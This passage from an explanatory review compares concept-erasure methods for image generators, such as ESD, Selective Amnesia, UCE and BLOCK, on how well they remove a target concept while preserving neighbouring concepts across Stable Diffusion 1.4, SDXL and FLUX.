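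When only one class was erased, the new method was slightly better than its rivals at equal forgetting. After complete removal of the bluetick, a breed of hound, recognition of the other breeds was 75.9% with the new method and 73.3% with RECE. After complete removal of a flower called the alpine sea holly, recognition of other flowers was 82.1% with the new method and 81.6% with SLD, the nearest rival. The gap was much larger when the researchers erased ten dog breeds at once. The new method left 26.8% of the targets recognisable and kept 91.9% of the other breeds, while ESD left 24.8% and kept only 35.6%. At nearly equal forgetting, this difference is too large to dismiss. But neither method erased the ten breeds completely, and methods that removed nearly all of the target pictures kept less than 20% of the rest. According to the paper, raising a and lowering b can strengthen an incomplete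 erasure, with some loss of quality.

An older method, *Selective Amnesia* (2023), carries elastic weight consolidation and replay over to erasure. As *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) describes it, the loss has three parts:

L = error on replacement pictures for the target + λ · Σ (F_i/2) · (θ_i − θ_i*)² + error on pictures of the remaining concepts

The replacement for an artist's style is a generic "painting", and for a cartoon figure, an "animated character". The middle term is meant to penalise changes to important weights, but the benchmark prints a minus sign before it, which would reward such changes and looks like a slip. The term also can't separate concepts that rely on the same weights. The last term replays pictures the model generated itself, so it can protect only the concepts that those pictures show.

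None of these results refutes the limit proposed by Wang and colleagues, who did not include CARE or the neighbour-aware method among the 13 methods they studied. To refute it, a method would have to erase a high-overlap target so thoroughly that nothing, including indirect prompts, could bring it back, while barely changing the neighbours' activations. CARE's main tests use prompts that name the target, and Tom Cruise is a more distant neighbour of Bruce Lee than a mare is of a horse. The newer methods do show that earlier ones fell well short of the best possible trade-off. Overlap makes some damage likely when an erasure is thorough, but how much of it is unavoidable remains unknown.

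### The same erasure on three generators

Wang and colleagues come closest to comparing model sizes. In an appendix, they applied ESD to Stable Diffusion 1.4, its successor SDXL, and FLUX. Their image networks have about 0.9, 2.6 and 12 billion parameters respectively. Each table cell gives the percentage of the target removed, then the percentage of the neighbours' original score that remained.

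| Erased concept | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 75 / 93.5 | 77 / 77.1 | 78 / 35.6 |
| Cat | 66 / 87.4 | 99 / 90.9 | 83 / 37.8 |
| Castle | 88 / 83.0 | 91 / 85.0 | 85 / 40.5 |

The paper's text compares all three generators only for the dog, where the degree of forgetting was nearly equal and the neighbours did worse with each step up in model size. For the cat and the castle, however, the neighbours did slightly better in SDXL than in the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4. SDXL also lost far more of the cat itself, and it did slightly better on both measures for the castle. Only FLUX was consistently worse. Its unrelated concepts kept 95% to 99% of their score, so the damage was concentrated on the neighbours.

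These models differ in more than size. FLUX processes text and image together, so it lacks the separate cross-attention layers that ESD was designed to change. It also uses another text encoder, T5, whereas the two older models use versions of CLIP's. The same training recipe therefore acts on different components, and its settings may suit one model much better than another. Wang and colleagues caution that neighbour scores aren't strictly comparable across the three models.

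The overlap measure, κ, doesn't explain the differences either. The castle's κ was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.72 in SDXL, yet its neighbours did no worse in SDXL. In FLUX, κ was near 1 even for airplanes and teapots, so it could not distinguish related from unrelated concepts. The T5 encoder showed no overlap between neighbours for any of the five targets, so the damage in FLUX probably arises inside the image network.

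For closed-form edits, the size of the image network might matter less. The UCE formula shifts a neighbour's output by a share that depends on how the text embeddings overlap. A larger image network with the same text encoder would leave that share unchanged, although its later layers could respond differently to the shift. A wider or better text encoder could reduce the share. Studies that measure a generator's size only by its total parameter count can't distinguish the effect of a larger image network from that of a different text encoder.

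Two generators from the same family would make a fairer test of the effect of size. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) applied a method called BLOCK to FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5, and Infinity-2B and Infinity-8B, two sizes of a model that builds a picture in stages of increasing resolution. BLOCK replaces the narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network with one that separates the text into many distinct features, then disables those tied to the target. They report that it beat earlier methods on every model. Because this result compares methods, it doesn't establish whether Infinity-8B lost less of the neighbouring concepts than Infinity-2B at the same degree of forgetting. BLOCK also acts before the text reaches most of the generator's parameters, so even a matched comparison would reveal little about whether the larger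 model's extra parameters help to keep neighbouring concepts apart.
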